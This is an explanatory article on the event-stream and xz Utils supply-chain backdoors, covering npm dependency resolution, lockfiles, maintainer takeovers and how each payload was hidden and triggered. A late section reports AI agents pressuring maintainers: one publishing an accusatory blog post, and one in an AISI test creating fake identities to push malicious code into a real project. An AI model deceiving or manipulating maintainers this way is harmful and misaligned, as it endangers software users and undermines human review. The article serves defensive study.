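# The event-stream and xz Utils backdoors, and what they imply for dependency gates on AI coding agents

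## How outside code reaches developer machines and build servers

Most of the code in a modern application comes from outside the organisation that ships it. Programmers download components for common jobs, such as reading a compressed file or moving data between parts of a program, and those components need further components. Outside code that a program needs is called a dependency. Anyone who puts hostile code into a popular dependency can reach thousands of organisations without breaking into any of them. Russ Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, defines such a supply chain attack in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* as "the insertion of nefarious open source code into trusted software before delivery".

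Two of the best-documented cases are event-stream and xz Utils. In the autumn of 2018, event-stream, a small JavaScript package, pulled in code for stealing bitcoin. The February and March 2024 releases of xz Utils, a compression library, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into Linux servers. Both attacks began when a volunteer maintainer gave a helpful newcomer the right to publish releases.

An organisation could try to defend itself by logging every outside file the first time it arrives and blocking unfamiliar files from running until they pass a check. Whether this would have stopped the event-stream or xz Utils attack, and what that implies when an AI coding agent does the installing, depends largely on which file arrives, who made it, and when its code first runs.

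### One install, step by step

A package manager is a tool that finds, downloads and installs dependencies. The most widely used one for JavaScript, npm, gets them from a public registry of the same name. By September 2024 that registry held more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025).

To add an npm package, a developer types a command or edits a file called package.json. The new entry in that file pairs the package's name with a rule about acceptable versions, usually a range. The range "^1.2.0", for instance, accepts 1.2.0 and every later release below 2.0.0, including releases that nobody has written yet. The npm command writes this kind of range by default. It relies on semantic versioning, a convention under which publishers raise the first number only when a change would break existing uses.

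npm then has to turn the range into one version, and it generally takes the newest that fits. The same package.json can therefore produce one program on Monday and a slightly different one on Tuesday. This is useful, since a security fix reaches users at their next install without any effort on their part. A malicious release spreads in exactly the same way. Cox (2026), in *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, a lecture at MIT, argued that npm needs to end its policy of always downloading the latest version of everything.

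The chosen package has its own dependencies, each with a version range, and npm resolves these and their dependencies in turn until none are missing. These transitive dependencies are chosen by the maintainers of other packages, and they far outnumber the ones the developer chose directly. In a sample of 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, He and colleagues found a median of 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in the finished product. With development tools included, the medians were 23 and 848.

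npm downloads a package's files and unpacks them into the project's folder, both on the developer's own machine and on the continuous integration (CI) host, a server that automatically builds and tests the code whenever someone changes it. Both machines are good targets because they tend to hold passwords and publishing keys.

Outside code may first run at install time, because npm packages can include scripts that npm runs during installation. GitHub, which owns npm, explained in 2026 that attackers use these scripts to steal credentials because they spread malware faster than code that runs only when a program uses the package. In July 2026 GitHub turned the scripts off by default in npm version 12 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Developers must now approve the packages whose scripts they want to run, and npm records the approvals in the project's package.json.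 GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which npm refuses dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or a web address unless the user has allowed them.

The new default does not protect against code that runs at build time, when a developer or a CI host assembles the finished program, or at run time, when that program loads and uses the package. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) analysed a compromise of npm packages from the AsyncAPI project in which the malicious code ran on import, when a program loaded the package. The event-stream code did not need an install script either, because it ran during a build and later inside the finished app.

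### What a lockfile fixes and what it leaves open

Teams that want to avoid unexpected version changes use a lockfile. After npm resolves all the version ranges, it writes the result to package-lock.json, which the team stores with its own code. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the lockfile records each package's exact version, the address it came from, whether it has an install script, and a digest. The digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the package file that changes if any byte of the file changes. A colleague's laptop or a CI host that installs from the lockfile therefore gets exactly the same files, even if publishers have released new versions since.

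*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,859 active open-source projects across seven package managers and found lockfiles in 81.4% of them. It also found that if the lockfile and package.json disagree, npm's ordinary install command, npm install, silently overrides the lockfile with versions that suit package.json. A stricter command, npm ci, stops with an error.

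Even a strictly enforced lockfile protects only the application at the root of the dependency tree, as He and colleagues point out. A package's author cannot pass a lockfile on to people who install the package, so their machines resolve its version ranges again. npm used to read a lockfile included in a package's archive, but version 12 ignores such files. Regenerating the application's lockfile also resolves the version ranges again.

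Some developers specify an exact version for every direct dependency instead of a range, which is called pinning. In a simulation by He and colleagues, covering 20,000 packages and projects over a year, pinning barely helped because packages further down the tree still declared ranges. The median project had 60 links through which a new release could enter automatically, compared with 65 without pinning. In trees of 498 packages or more, pinning increased exposure because of how npm resolves conflicting versions.

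Cox explains that Go's central database stores the digest of each package version the first time anyone requests it and holds everyone to that digest from then on. This "trust on first use" guarantees that someone who downloads the same version later, on another computer, gets the same code, but it does not make the code trustworthy. An npm lockfile has the same weakness. If a malicious release was the newest one when somebody generated the file, the lockfile pins that release.

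Gamage and colleagues note that developers may read a lockfile during code review to see which dependencies a change brings in, though some of those they interviewed complained that it is hard to read. Code review is one of two points where a person can step in. The other is when someone chooses the package and types the install command. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands, including package installs, to complete a task. If the agent picks the package itself and nobody reads the resulting change, no person checks the dependency at either point.

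### Two supply routes

On npm, a publisher (the person or account with the right to issue releases of a package) uploads an archive to the registry, and users' machines download it from there. No one has to approve it in between. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes the barriers to publishing on registries like npm as intentionally low. The archive also need not match the code in the project's public repository, where most people who inspect the code would look.

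A Linux library goes through more steps before it reaches users. Its developers, known as "upstream", publish a release tarball, a compressed archive of the source code. A packager at a distribution such as Debian or Fedora imports the tarball, may patch it, and has the distribution's servers compile it into a binary package, which users install. Debian moves new packages from "unstable" to "testing" and eventually into a stable release. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the first backdoored version of xz entered unstable on 26 February 2024 and reached testing on 5 March. It never reached a stable release.

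So at least one more person handles the software before it reaches the user, but that person works from the tarball, which can differ from the repository for good reasons. Maintainers generate some build files in advance to save packagers the work, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) treats the resulting difference as normal. The xz attacker relied on this. Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, wrote in his disclosure on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) that part of it existed only in the tarballs. Lasse Collin, the library's long-time maintainer, confirmed under his handle Larhzu (2024) that the newcomer had created and signed both affected archives. The signatures were therefore genuine, and the newcomer was authorized to publish the releases.

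Debian compares source archives with digests it has recorded. According to Cox, the attacker therefore could not tamper with an existing version of xz and had to issue a new one. This made the attack harder but did not stop it. After the backdoor was disclosed, the Arch Linux distribution switched to building xz from the Git repository instead of the tarball.

Event-stream was distributed both through npm and as an RPM, the binary package format used by Red Hat and Fedora. Red Hat's *Malicious dependencies in the nodejs ecosystem (event-stream)* reports that neither Red Hat nor Fedora ever packaged the malicious version, so only people who installed from npm were at risk. Red Hat does not say that anyone examined the release and rejected it. The packagers may simply not have updated to it.

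### The two incidents and their dates

Event-stream is a JavaScript package for working with streams of data. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), 3,931 other packages depended on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, gave publishing rights to a volunteer known as right9ctrl. In September 2018 the volunteer added a new dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. An October release of flatmap-stream contained malicious code aimed at a single application, the bitcoin wallet Copay. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) quotes Copay's confirmation that the code shipped in Copay versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0.

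Xz Utils is far more deeply embedded. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the number of Debian and Ubuntu packages that use it at nearly 30,000. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor targeted sshd, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The OpenSSH project, which develops sshd, had never chosen to depend on xz. But Debian and several other distributions had patched sshd to use a library from systemd, the Linux service manager, and that library loaded xz's compression code. Freund, who works on the Postgres database at Microsoft, noticed that sshd was using more processor time than it should. By then the backdoor had spread to several frequently updated Linux distributions. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident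 response centre, lists openSUSE Tumbleweed as affected from 7 to 28 March and Kali from 26 to 29 March.

The event-stream dates below come from Snyk and the xz dates from *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

| | event-stream | xz Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing rights gained | August or early September 2018; right9ctrl's first release on 5 September | Commit access by 30 December 2022; Jia Tan's first release on 18 March 2023 |
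| First malicious release | 5 October 2018 (flatmap-stream 0.1.1) | 24 February 2024 (xz 5.6.0) |
| Discovery | 20 November 2018, after a report of an odd warning on 29 October | 28 March 2024, made public on 29 March |
| Removal | 26 November 2018, from npm | 28 March 2024, when Debian went back to older code |

Other accounts differ somewhat. Red Hat says the malicious version of event-stream was on npm for around two weeks, which is much too short. For xz, Debian's official advisory, Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, counts every package version as compromised starting with one uploaded on 1 February. That upload came more than three weeks before the release of 5.6.0, so Debian was probably being cautious.

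npm's account blurs a more important distinction. It names the malicious version of flatmap-stream and then gives 9 September as the day the package became a dependency of event-stream, in version 3.3.6, so that a reader could easily take the two for one event. They were 26 days apart. On 9 September an install of event-stream 3.3.6 brought in nothing harmful. From 5 October a fresh install of the same version, identical to the last byte, brought in the attack, because event-stream had declared a range for flatmap-stream and the new release fell inside it.

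## How the attackers gained the right to publish

right9ctrl wrote that range into event-stream four days after publishing a first release of the package. No one had stolen a password: Tarr had handed over the right to publish, as Lasse Collin later did at xz.

### Tarr gives event-stream away

Tarr published the first releases of event-stream in 2011. By 2018 he owned 422 packages on npm by Snyk's count, though *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) puts the number above 450. Event-stream had more than 1.5 million downloads a week, but its last release was two years old. When the attack became public, Tarr explained on the forum Hacker News that someone had emailed him offering to maintain the module, "so I gave it to him". He added that he earned nothing from it and had not used it for years. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018)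 reproduces his comment.

right9ctrl's offer to help with event-stream included a plausible task, adding a function called flatmap. In 2015 a GitHub user had asked whether event-stream would welcome the function, and Tarr had replied that he would accept a contribution. On 5 August 2018, before the offer, an npm account in the name of Antonio Macias published flatmap-stream, a harmless package that supplied the function. Snyk speculates that the attacker had found the 2015 exchange and planned the approach around it.

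According to Arvanitis and colleagues, right9ctrl approached Tarr between 5 August and 4 September. Tarr accepted and gave right9ctrl two separate permissions, one to change the source code on GitHub and one to publish on npm.

On 4 and 5 September right9ctrl updated event-stream's dependencies, added and tidied some usage examples, and edited the readme file. Version 3.3.5, released on 5 September, contained nothing harmful. Arvanitis and colleagues suggest that these changes may have been meant to win Tarr's trust. But by their own chronology Tarr had already handed over the rights, so the changes could only have reassured him afterwards, or made the new maintainer look normal to the 62 GitHub users who had signed up for the project's notifications.

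Tarr gave his reasons on 26 November in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018). He had written the module for fun, while learning, and had since moved on to better ones. He compared maintaining a popular package to his promotion from dishwasher to cook, which brought far more responsibility for another 50 cents an hour, but the package brought no raise at all. He had shared publishing rights with other people before, and he described this as a widespread custom since npm's early days. He wrote that right9ctrl "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

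Many developers blamed Tarr for trusting a stranger. He replied that code is easy to share but that "no one wants to share the responsibility for maintaining that code", and suggested that users either pay maintainers or, preferably, help with maintenance themselves. His reply convincingly explains why he accepted right9ctrl's offer, and nothing published about right9ctrl's conduct before the transfer would have marked the offer as hostile. The reply is a weaker defence of how complete the transfer was, because sharing publishing rights does not require giving up one's own. Tarr had none left on npm by the time the backdoor was discovered, and Snyk leaves open whether he gave them up or right9ctrl removed him.

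### Jia Tan becomes a maintainer of xz

Collin, too, was an unpaid volunteer looking after widely used code. He had maintained xz since 2009, and about ten people were active on the project's chat channel. Jia Tan sent a first patch on 29 October 2021, adding a small settings file for text editors, and a second a month later. Collin merged the first of Tan's changes in February 2022. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes these early patches as fine even in retrospect.

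The pressure began on 22 April 2022, when someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Tan's patches had not been merged. Collin had already merged four others. On 19 May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Tan had been helping him privately and "might have a bigger role in the future". Kumar's complaints grew harsher, and a 7 June message from Kumar said there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer.

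Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest. His "ability to care" had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues, and he reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar replied on 14 June, "Right now you choke your repo". A week later Ens said he was sorry about the mental health issues but asked why Collin did not hand over one of his two versions, since "the community desires more". On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress.

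Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, when the list had seen one complaint from Kumar and one polite question from Ens. He also told the list that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer. The later emails may have hurried him, but an overworked maintainer with one capable helper might well have made the same choice without them. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the campaign worked, which is a stronger claim than the order of the emails supports.

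Tan's authority then grew in small steps. In September 2022 Tan told the mailing list what the next major release would contain. In November Collin set up a shared address for bug reports and named both of them as maintainers in the project's readme. By 30 December Tan could merge changes directly. Collin built version 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023, and Tan built 5.4.2 on 18 March. (*Wolves in the Repository* dates Tan's first release to 13 December 2022.) On 20 March Tan took over as the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub. Any project that takes on a second maintainer might go through the same steps.

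Tan also did a great deal of real work. *Wolves in the Repository* finds that most of it was documentation and translation, which is useful, steady and unlikely to attract close review. Tan was more active than Collin in making announcements and answering users' questions. Only eight commits, or recorded changes, were malicious.

Collin later reviewed Tan's work change by change and posted his notes on the website of Tukaani, the project that includes xz. Most entries read "OK". Others describe ordinary friction between colleagues. Tan introduced a memory leak that Collin fixed a few days later, and Collin accepted some additions to the code that he thought were useless because Tan kept insisting on them.

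*Validating tarballs against git repositories* (Lucas, 2024), a discussion among Debian developers, quotes Russ Allbery on the "sad irony" of the case. Collin had tried to follow the advice people give overloaded maintainers, which is to find a co-maintainer and not hold up work they have no time to vet in detail.

### What nobody has established

The emails, code changes and handovers are all public, but we can only infer who was behind the names. Some of those inferences are much stronger than others.

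Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, fake accounts that let one person or group pose as several people. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses in the campaign had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in data leaked from hacked websites. Lucas calls Kumar "a likely fake person" and wonders about Ens. A third name, Hans Jansen, contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later needed, then reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the compromised release. *Wolves in the Repository* reports that the accounts behaved similarly but that no direct links between them were found. The connection between right9ctrl and Antonio Macias is also circumstantial. One account published flatmap-stream, and the other added it to event-stream.

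There is less evidence that a government employed Tan. Every commit records a time zone, and a few of Tan's were two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, suspected that Tan made these while visiting an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied in the same thread that Collin had handled many of these commits, which could have changed the time zone. Two days later, a script by Bachmeyer (2024) helped Colomar find a mistake in his analysis. Collin also wrote in his review notes that he and Tan sometimes agreed to record work under each other's names, and that this explains one of the commits thought to be suspicious. The remaining argument, that only a state would have had the patience, is a reasonable guess about motive and budget but doesn't identify anyone.

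Freund also considered whether someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer. He doubted it, because Tan had publicly discussed supposed fixes for the problems the backdoor caused.

### A month against more than two years

right9ctrl needed at most 31 days to get from the publication of flatmap-stream to a release of event-stream. Tan took more than 16 months to get from a first patch to version 5.4.2, then waited another 11 months before releasing the backdoor. The difference has a lot to do with what each maintainer wanted. Tarr was glad to be rid of a package he no longer used, and there is no sign that anyone pressed him. Collin still cared about xz and wanted help with it, so Tan had to become someone he would work with every week.

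This also explains why the two attackers did their clean work at different points. Tan earned the role through clean work, while right9ctrl got it by sending an email and then spent two days making small edits. A rule requiring new publishers to have a long record of good contributions would have excluded right9ctrl, but Tan would easily have met it.

Collin kept more control of his project than Tarr did, which helped him respond once the attack was public. Tarr could not remove the bad version of event-stream from npm, so he had to email npm's support staff. He also suggested two other developers who might take over the package. Collin, writing as Larhzu, explained that he alone had access to the main Tukaani website and the original code server, while Tan's access was limited to what GitHub hosted. Collin could therefore disconnect the web address for Tan's pages, stop the shared email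 address from forwarding to Tan, and move the project back to its old home. He could not use his GitHub account at first, because GitHub suspended both his and Tan's accounts and did not restore his until 2 April. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the disclosure. In the meantime, the Linux distributions had to replace the bad versions themselves.

### Later attempts, by people and by AI agents

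On 15 April 2024, less than three weeks after Freund's disclosure, two open-source organisations warned that xz might not be an isolated case. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, described a series of similar emails sent under different names to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The senders urged the foundation to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, without identifying any, and asked to be made maintainers. The foundation gave none of them access. It noticed the same pattern at two popular projects that it did not host, and alerted their leaders and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

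Ginn and Arasaratnam compare the approach to Jia Tan's. In one respect it was closer to right9ctrl's, because the senders had done little for the project before asking to control it. The alert did not establish what they would have done with that control. The warning signs it lists include persistent requests from near-strangers, endorsements from other unknown accounts, and false urgency. It also advises maintainers to be wary of exchanges that leave them feeling inadequate, which fits what Kumar and Ens wrote to Collin.

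By 2026 some of the accounts pressing maintainers belonged to AI agents. In February Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request (a proposed code change) from an agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh called this an influence operation against "a supply chain gatekeeper", as Willison (2026) recounts. The agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents. The OpenClaw project itself displayed badges showing how many of a contributor's changes it had accepted, and people copied other contributors' pull requests to collect badges and look trustworthy, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

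The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more serious case. In July 2026, the institute ran AI agents 122 times on simulated hacking challenges, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Without being instructed to deceive anyone, it researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code.

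Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent then used one account to argue with him and keep insisting on approval, and another to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change.

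The second account played much the same role as Kumar and Ens had in 2022, and it nearly worked on the one person who had read the code properly. AISI cautions that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. The agent also had a smaller aim than Tan. It was trying to get one change accepted, not to gain the right to publish, and it used new accounts without years of good work behind them.

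### Has AI made takeovers cheaper?

*Wolves in the Repository* argues that language models would probably have reduced the work Tan had to do. Tan already used automation, including a grammar checker and apparently machine translation, and most of the work was the kind language models do well. The AISI incident adds evidence that an agent can invent supporters and keep up an argument with little human effort. AI has therefore very likely reduced the labour needed to attempt a takeover. But none of the 2026 cases is a completed takeover, and none includes a comparison of the effort required, so they do not yet show that AI has made successful takeovers easier.

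How much effort AI could save an attacker also depends on the target. right9ctrl took over event-stream with so little effort that AI could hardly have reduced it. Tan's takeover of xz Utils required years of competent work, which AI could now largely supply, but Collin also had to get used to working with him, and producing code faster does not necessarily speed that up.

AI may have more effect on the maintainers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that low-quality AI submissions have mostly hit the largest projects, which have more people and money to deal with them, and that maintainers of smaller projects fear they will be next. Large numbers of these submissions could leave more maintainers as worn out as Tarr and Collin were, and as grateful for help. They could also make maintainers more suspicious of strangers. AISI says human judgment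 and caution about AI-generated code helped prevent the worst outcomes in its own incident.

### Why checking the publisher did not help

A registry or a Linux packager can check whether each new release comes from someone entitled to make it. npm checks the account that uploads a package, and a packager can check a tarball's signature against the maintainer's key. Both checks help against someone who steals access. A second login factor may keep out someone with a stolen password, and a signature from the wrong key will not match. The real owner may also notice a release they never made.

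In a maintainer takeover, the attacker has no need to steal credentials, so there is no theft to detect. right9ctrl logged in to an account that Tarr had authorised, and Tan signed the xz tarballs with Tan's own key. Stronger passwords, a second login factor or better protection of keys would not have stopped either attacker, because these measures only keep other people from using an account or key. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* classifies event-stream as an attack by a malicious maintainer because an owner of the package carried it out. Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend two-factor login and tight limits on publishing rights, but they concede that these "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack".

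The check is even less informative for flatmap-stream. The package had never had a trusted author, so the attacker did not have to take it over from one. It was only two months old when the harmful version appeared.

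## How the code entered trusted builds and stayed inactive

Both attackers published clean releases first. They later shipped harmful code in files that Copay's developers and the Linux distributions had good reason to download, but the code did nothing on most of the machines it reached.

### A clean package and its next release

On 9 September 2018, right9ctrl published event-stream 3.3.6, which added flatmap-stream as a dependency. The version of flatmap-stream available then, 0.1.0, contained the promised function and nothing harmful. But event-stream's package.json specified a range of versions starting at 0.1.0. npm interprets such ranges narrowly when a version number begins with zero, because young software tends to change a lot. The range therefore excluded 0.2.0 but still allowed 0.1.1.

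A week later, on 16 September, right9ctrl released event-stream 4.0.0 without flatmap-stream. According to Snyk, the account's last known work on event-stream was a change to its search keywords on 20 September. The malicious flatmap-stream 0.1.1 appeared on 5 October. By then, the newest version of event-stream had not used flatmap-stream for almost three weeks.

That October, neither event-stream's current code nor its latest version, 4.0.0, contained flatmap-stream. Projects that depended on version 3 were still at risk because their version ranges excluded 4.0.0, and the highest version below it was 3.3.6, which did contain flatmap-stream. Whatever the reason for the jump to 4.0.0, it kept these projects from receiving the removal. If right9ctrl had published the removal as 3.3.7, npm would have moved them to it at their next fresh install, and the attack would have lost much of its reach.

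Arvanitis and colleagues say that many projects declared a range starting at event-stream 3.3.5, which they describe as long stable. By Snyk's dates, right9ctrl released 3.3.5 only four days before 3.3.6. Version 3.3.4 had stood unchanged for two years, and a range starting there would also have let in 3.3.6.

npm's report is not the only account that muddles the dates. The abstract by Arvanitis and colleagues gives 5 October as the day a GitHub user announced the problem, which was really 20 November. The order matters because someone who inspected event-stream 3.3.6 and everything beneath it on 10 September would have found nothing wrong, and would have been right. A project with a lockfile from that week also kept installing the clean flatmap-stream 0.1.0 for as long as nobody regenerated the file.

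### From a test file to users' wallets

The flatmap-stream archive included a minified copy of its source code. Minifying is a routine step that strips comments and spaces and shortens names so that the code loads faster, but it also makes the code hard to read. The attacker added a small loader to this copy. The rest of the attack was in a separate file that looked like sample data for the package's tests, and it worked in three stages.

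First, the loader tried to decrypt part of the data file. It took the key from the information npm provides to running code about the project using the package. Only Copay's information worked. In any other project, the loader suppressed the decryption error and stopped. The GitHub user maths22 identified the target by trying the published details of npm packages one after another until the text became readable.

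The second stage ran on the computers that built Copay, but only during release builds for iPhone, Android or desktop, not during the developers' internal test builds. It inserted the final piece of code into a barcode library that Copay already used, which put the code in the finished app. It then restored the library file and its modification time. Arvanitis and colleagues conclude that the attacker knew Copay's inner workings very well. This did not require an insider, since anyone could read Copay's open-source code.

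The third stage ran on the phones and computers of Copay's users. It looked for wallets with large balances on the live bitcoin network and sent their private keys, which a thief needs to spend the money, to a server in Malaysia. The wallet's normal functions kept working. npm says the theft of account data was also limited to large accounts. Arvanitis and colleagues say the same in their overview, but in their line-by-line reading they find that the code sent basic account credentials whatever the balance, and sent private keys only when the balance was large.

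Copay first said that no public release contained the malicious code, but later confirmed the affected versions to npm. Its developers told users of those versions to assume that their keys might be compromised, update to 5.2.0, and send all their funds to a new wallet. Importing the old wallet's recovery phrase would not have helped, because the phrase regenerates the same keys.

### Millions of downloads for one target

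Snyk puts the number of downloads at 8 million. Arvanitis and colleagues give event-stream's usual traffic as about two million downloads a week in one place and more than 1.5 million in another. At those rates, event-stream would have had 11 to 15 million downloads between 5 October and 26 November, when npm removed the malicious package. Eight million is believable for downloads that included the harmful code, because some projects had older lockfiles and others had moved to 4.0.0.

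The sources differ more on how many other packages depended on event-stream. Snyk counted 3,931, while Arvanitis and colleagues give "more than 1500". Snyk left out scoped packages, which are published under the name of a user or organisation, so a complete count by the same method would be higher.

Neither number is a good measure of harm, because a CI host may download the same package many times a day, and npm stresses that the code had no effect outside Copay's particular setup. The numbers are a better guide to how much access the attacker had. Among the packages that depended on event-stream, Snyk lists nodemon, which restarts a program whenever a developer edits it, and a package for building extensions to Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. Tools like these run on programmers' own machines, which also hold their passwords and publishing keys. Snyk points out that the attacker could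 have targeted these developers, but instead the attacker waited for Copay's maker to build its app.

### Half in the repository, half in the tarball

The xz backdoor came in two parts, which Tan delivered by different routes. Tan hid the larger part, the payload (the code that did the harm), in two binary test files and added them to the project's public repository on 23 February 2024.

A compression library needs test files like these, some deliberately damaged, to check that it handles bad input correctly. According to project notes written long before Tan arrived, many of the files were made by hand and had no more readable source. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, observed that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the new files. This was a weak clue. A Debian developer's later audit, Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have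 been detected*, argues that adding test data without a test looked like ordinary sloppiness, and that only another xz developer could have noticed that it fell below the project's usual standard.

The smaller part was a build script that extracted the payload from the test files and put it into the compression library. Tan included the script in the release archives for 5.6.0, published on 24 February, and 5.6.1, published on 9 March, but it was never in the repository.

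GitHub automatically offers a copy of the repository's contents with every release, and these copies did not contain the script. The script was in separate archives that an xz maintainer prepared and uploaded by hand. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) counts four of these for 5.6.0, each with its own signature file. Distributions normally built xz from the uploaded archives. Someone could therefore download "xz 5.6.0" from the same page in two forms, only one of which could produce a backdoored library.

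The payload file and the build script did nothing without each other. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* calls the payload file "innocuous" if the build script does not merge it into the library. Collin, writing as Larhzu, agreed. He decided not to rewrite the repository's history to erase the files, even though antivirus programs would keep flagging them.

The script was also easy to miss because the uploaded archives always contained many files that were not in the repository. Optimized by Otto compared the two for version 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025. The archive added dozens of generated files, including a 26,434-line configuration script. It also contained a harmless 274-line file with the same name as the one Tan had altered. A packager who compared the 5.6.0 archive with the repository would therefore have found a new file of a familiar kind, written in a notation few people read fluently,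 among tens of thousands of other unmatched lines.

### What had to be true before the backdoor worked

The altered script first checked that the build was for Linux on 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, used the GNU compiler and linker, and was producing a Debian or RPM package. Otherwise it stopped. Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to hinder investigators. A researcher who compiled the malicious tarball without building a package would have got a clean library.

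Freund wrote in a follow-up on Openwall's list that people who built xz themselves might have avoided the backdoor, and that building from the repository did not produce it at all, even with the payload files present. He still recommended going back to an older version.

If the conditions held, the build produced a compression library with a backdoor. Many Linux programs load this library, but the backdoor targeted sshd, so it worked only on distributions that had patched sshd to work with systemd. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had done so, while Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not.

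The backdoor then checked whether sshd was running as it would on a real server. When Freund first started sshd by hand, outside systemd, the delay that had made him suspicious disappeared. The backdoor also looked for signs of debugging tools, which let an engineer watch code run step by step.

Even on a server where every condition was met, an administrator's login would have succeeded or failed as it should. The backdoor intercepted part of the check that sshd performs on a user's key, but Lins and colleagues explain that it obeyed commands only from the holder of one particular private key and passed everyone else on to the normal check. The visible difference was a delay. Freund measured about 0.8 seconds for a failed login, instead of 0.3.

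The route through systemd was also about to close. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz's code automatically, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says this would apparently have defeated the attack, and repeats a suggestion that it made Tan hurry. The formal proposal came after the release of version 5.6.0, so it cannot have hurried that version, although developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January. It could more easily have hurried 5.6.1, which came out four days after the project accepted the change.

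### The distributions that took it in

Most of the Linux systems that shipped the backdoored versions were test releases or rolling releases, which deliver new software continuously rather than in occasional large upgrades. The table combines dates from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* with the distributions' own notices: Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024), Kali Linux's *All about the xz-utils backdoor* (2024) and Arch Linux's *The xz package has been backdoored* (2024). The Ubuntu details come from OMG! Ubuntu's *Ubuntu 24.04 beta delayed*.

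| Distribution | Where the bad versions appeared | Dates in 2024 | Could the backdoor work there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Unstable, testing and experimental | From 26 February (unstable) or 5 March (testing) to 28 March | Yes |
| openSUSE | Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March | Yes |
| Kali Linux | Rolling release | 26 to 29 March | Yes |
| Fedora | Rawhide and Fedora 40 pre-releases | Until 29 March | Yes, in some builds |
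| Ubuntu | Proposed updates for 24.04, then in development | Builds after 26 February | Yes, for users who had turned on proposed updates |
| Arch Linux | Regular packages, installation media, virtual machine and container images | 24 February to 28 March | No |

Debian's stable release, openSUSE Leap, SUSE Linux Enterprise and Red Hat Enterprise Linux never included the xz backdoor. These are the systems companies mostly run on their servers, so the attack did not reach its most valuable targets.

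Arch most clearly shows the effect of the build conditions. It distributed both compromised versions of xz for over a month and at first told users to upgrade immediately. It later added that, to its knowledge, the malicious code had never entered its compiled packages, because the script acted only in Debian- and Fedora-style builds. Arch's sshd also did not load liblzma.

Fedora 40 is harder to judge. Fedora Magazine told users to treat pre-release installations from before 29 March as potentially compromised, but Red Hat's *Urgent security alert Fedora 41 and Rawhide users* (2024) said that Fedora 40 did not appear to be affected by the actual exploit. Fedora contributors who commented below the magazine's notice explain much of the difference. One build of 5.6.0, which testers could have received between about 2 and 6 March, was probably vulnerable. The backdoor could not run in the next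 build, made from the same tarball a few days later, because it needed a library feature that the packager had switched off for causing warnings.

The code might also have spread beyond Fedora, because Fedora 40 was the starting point for CentOS Stream 10, which Red Hat uses to develop its next enterprise system. Fedora Magazine estimated that if the backdoor had been discovered two or three months later, it would have reached Red Hat Enterprise Linux and its relatives, including Amazon Linux and Oracle Linux. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since the change to systemd would have protected any of them that adopted it in time.

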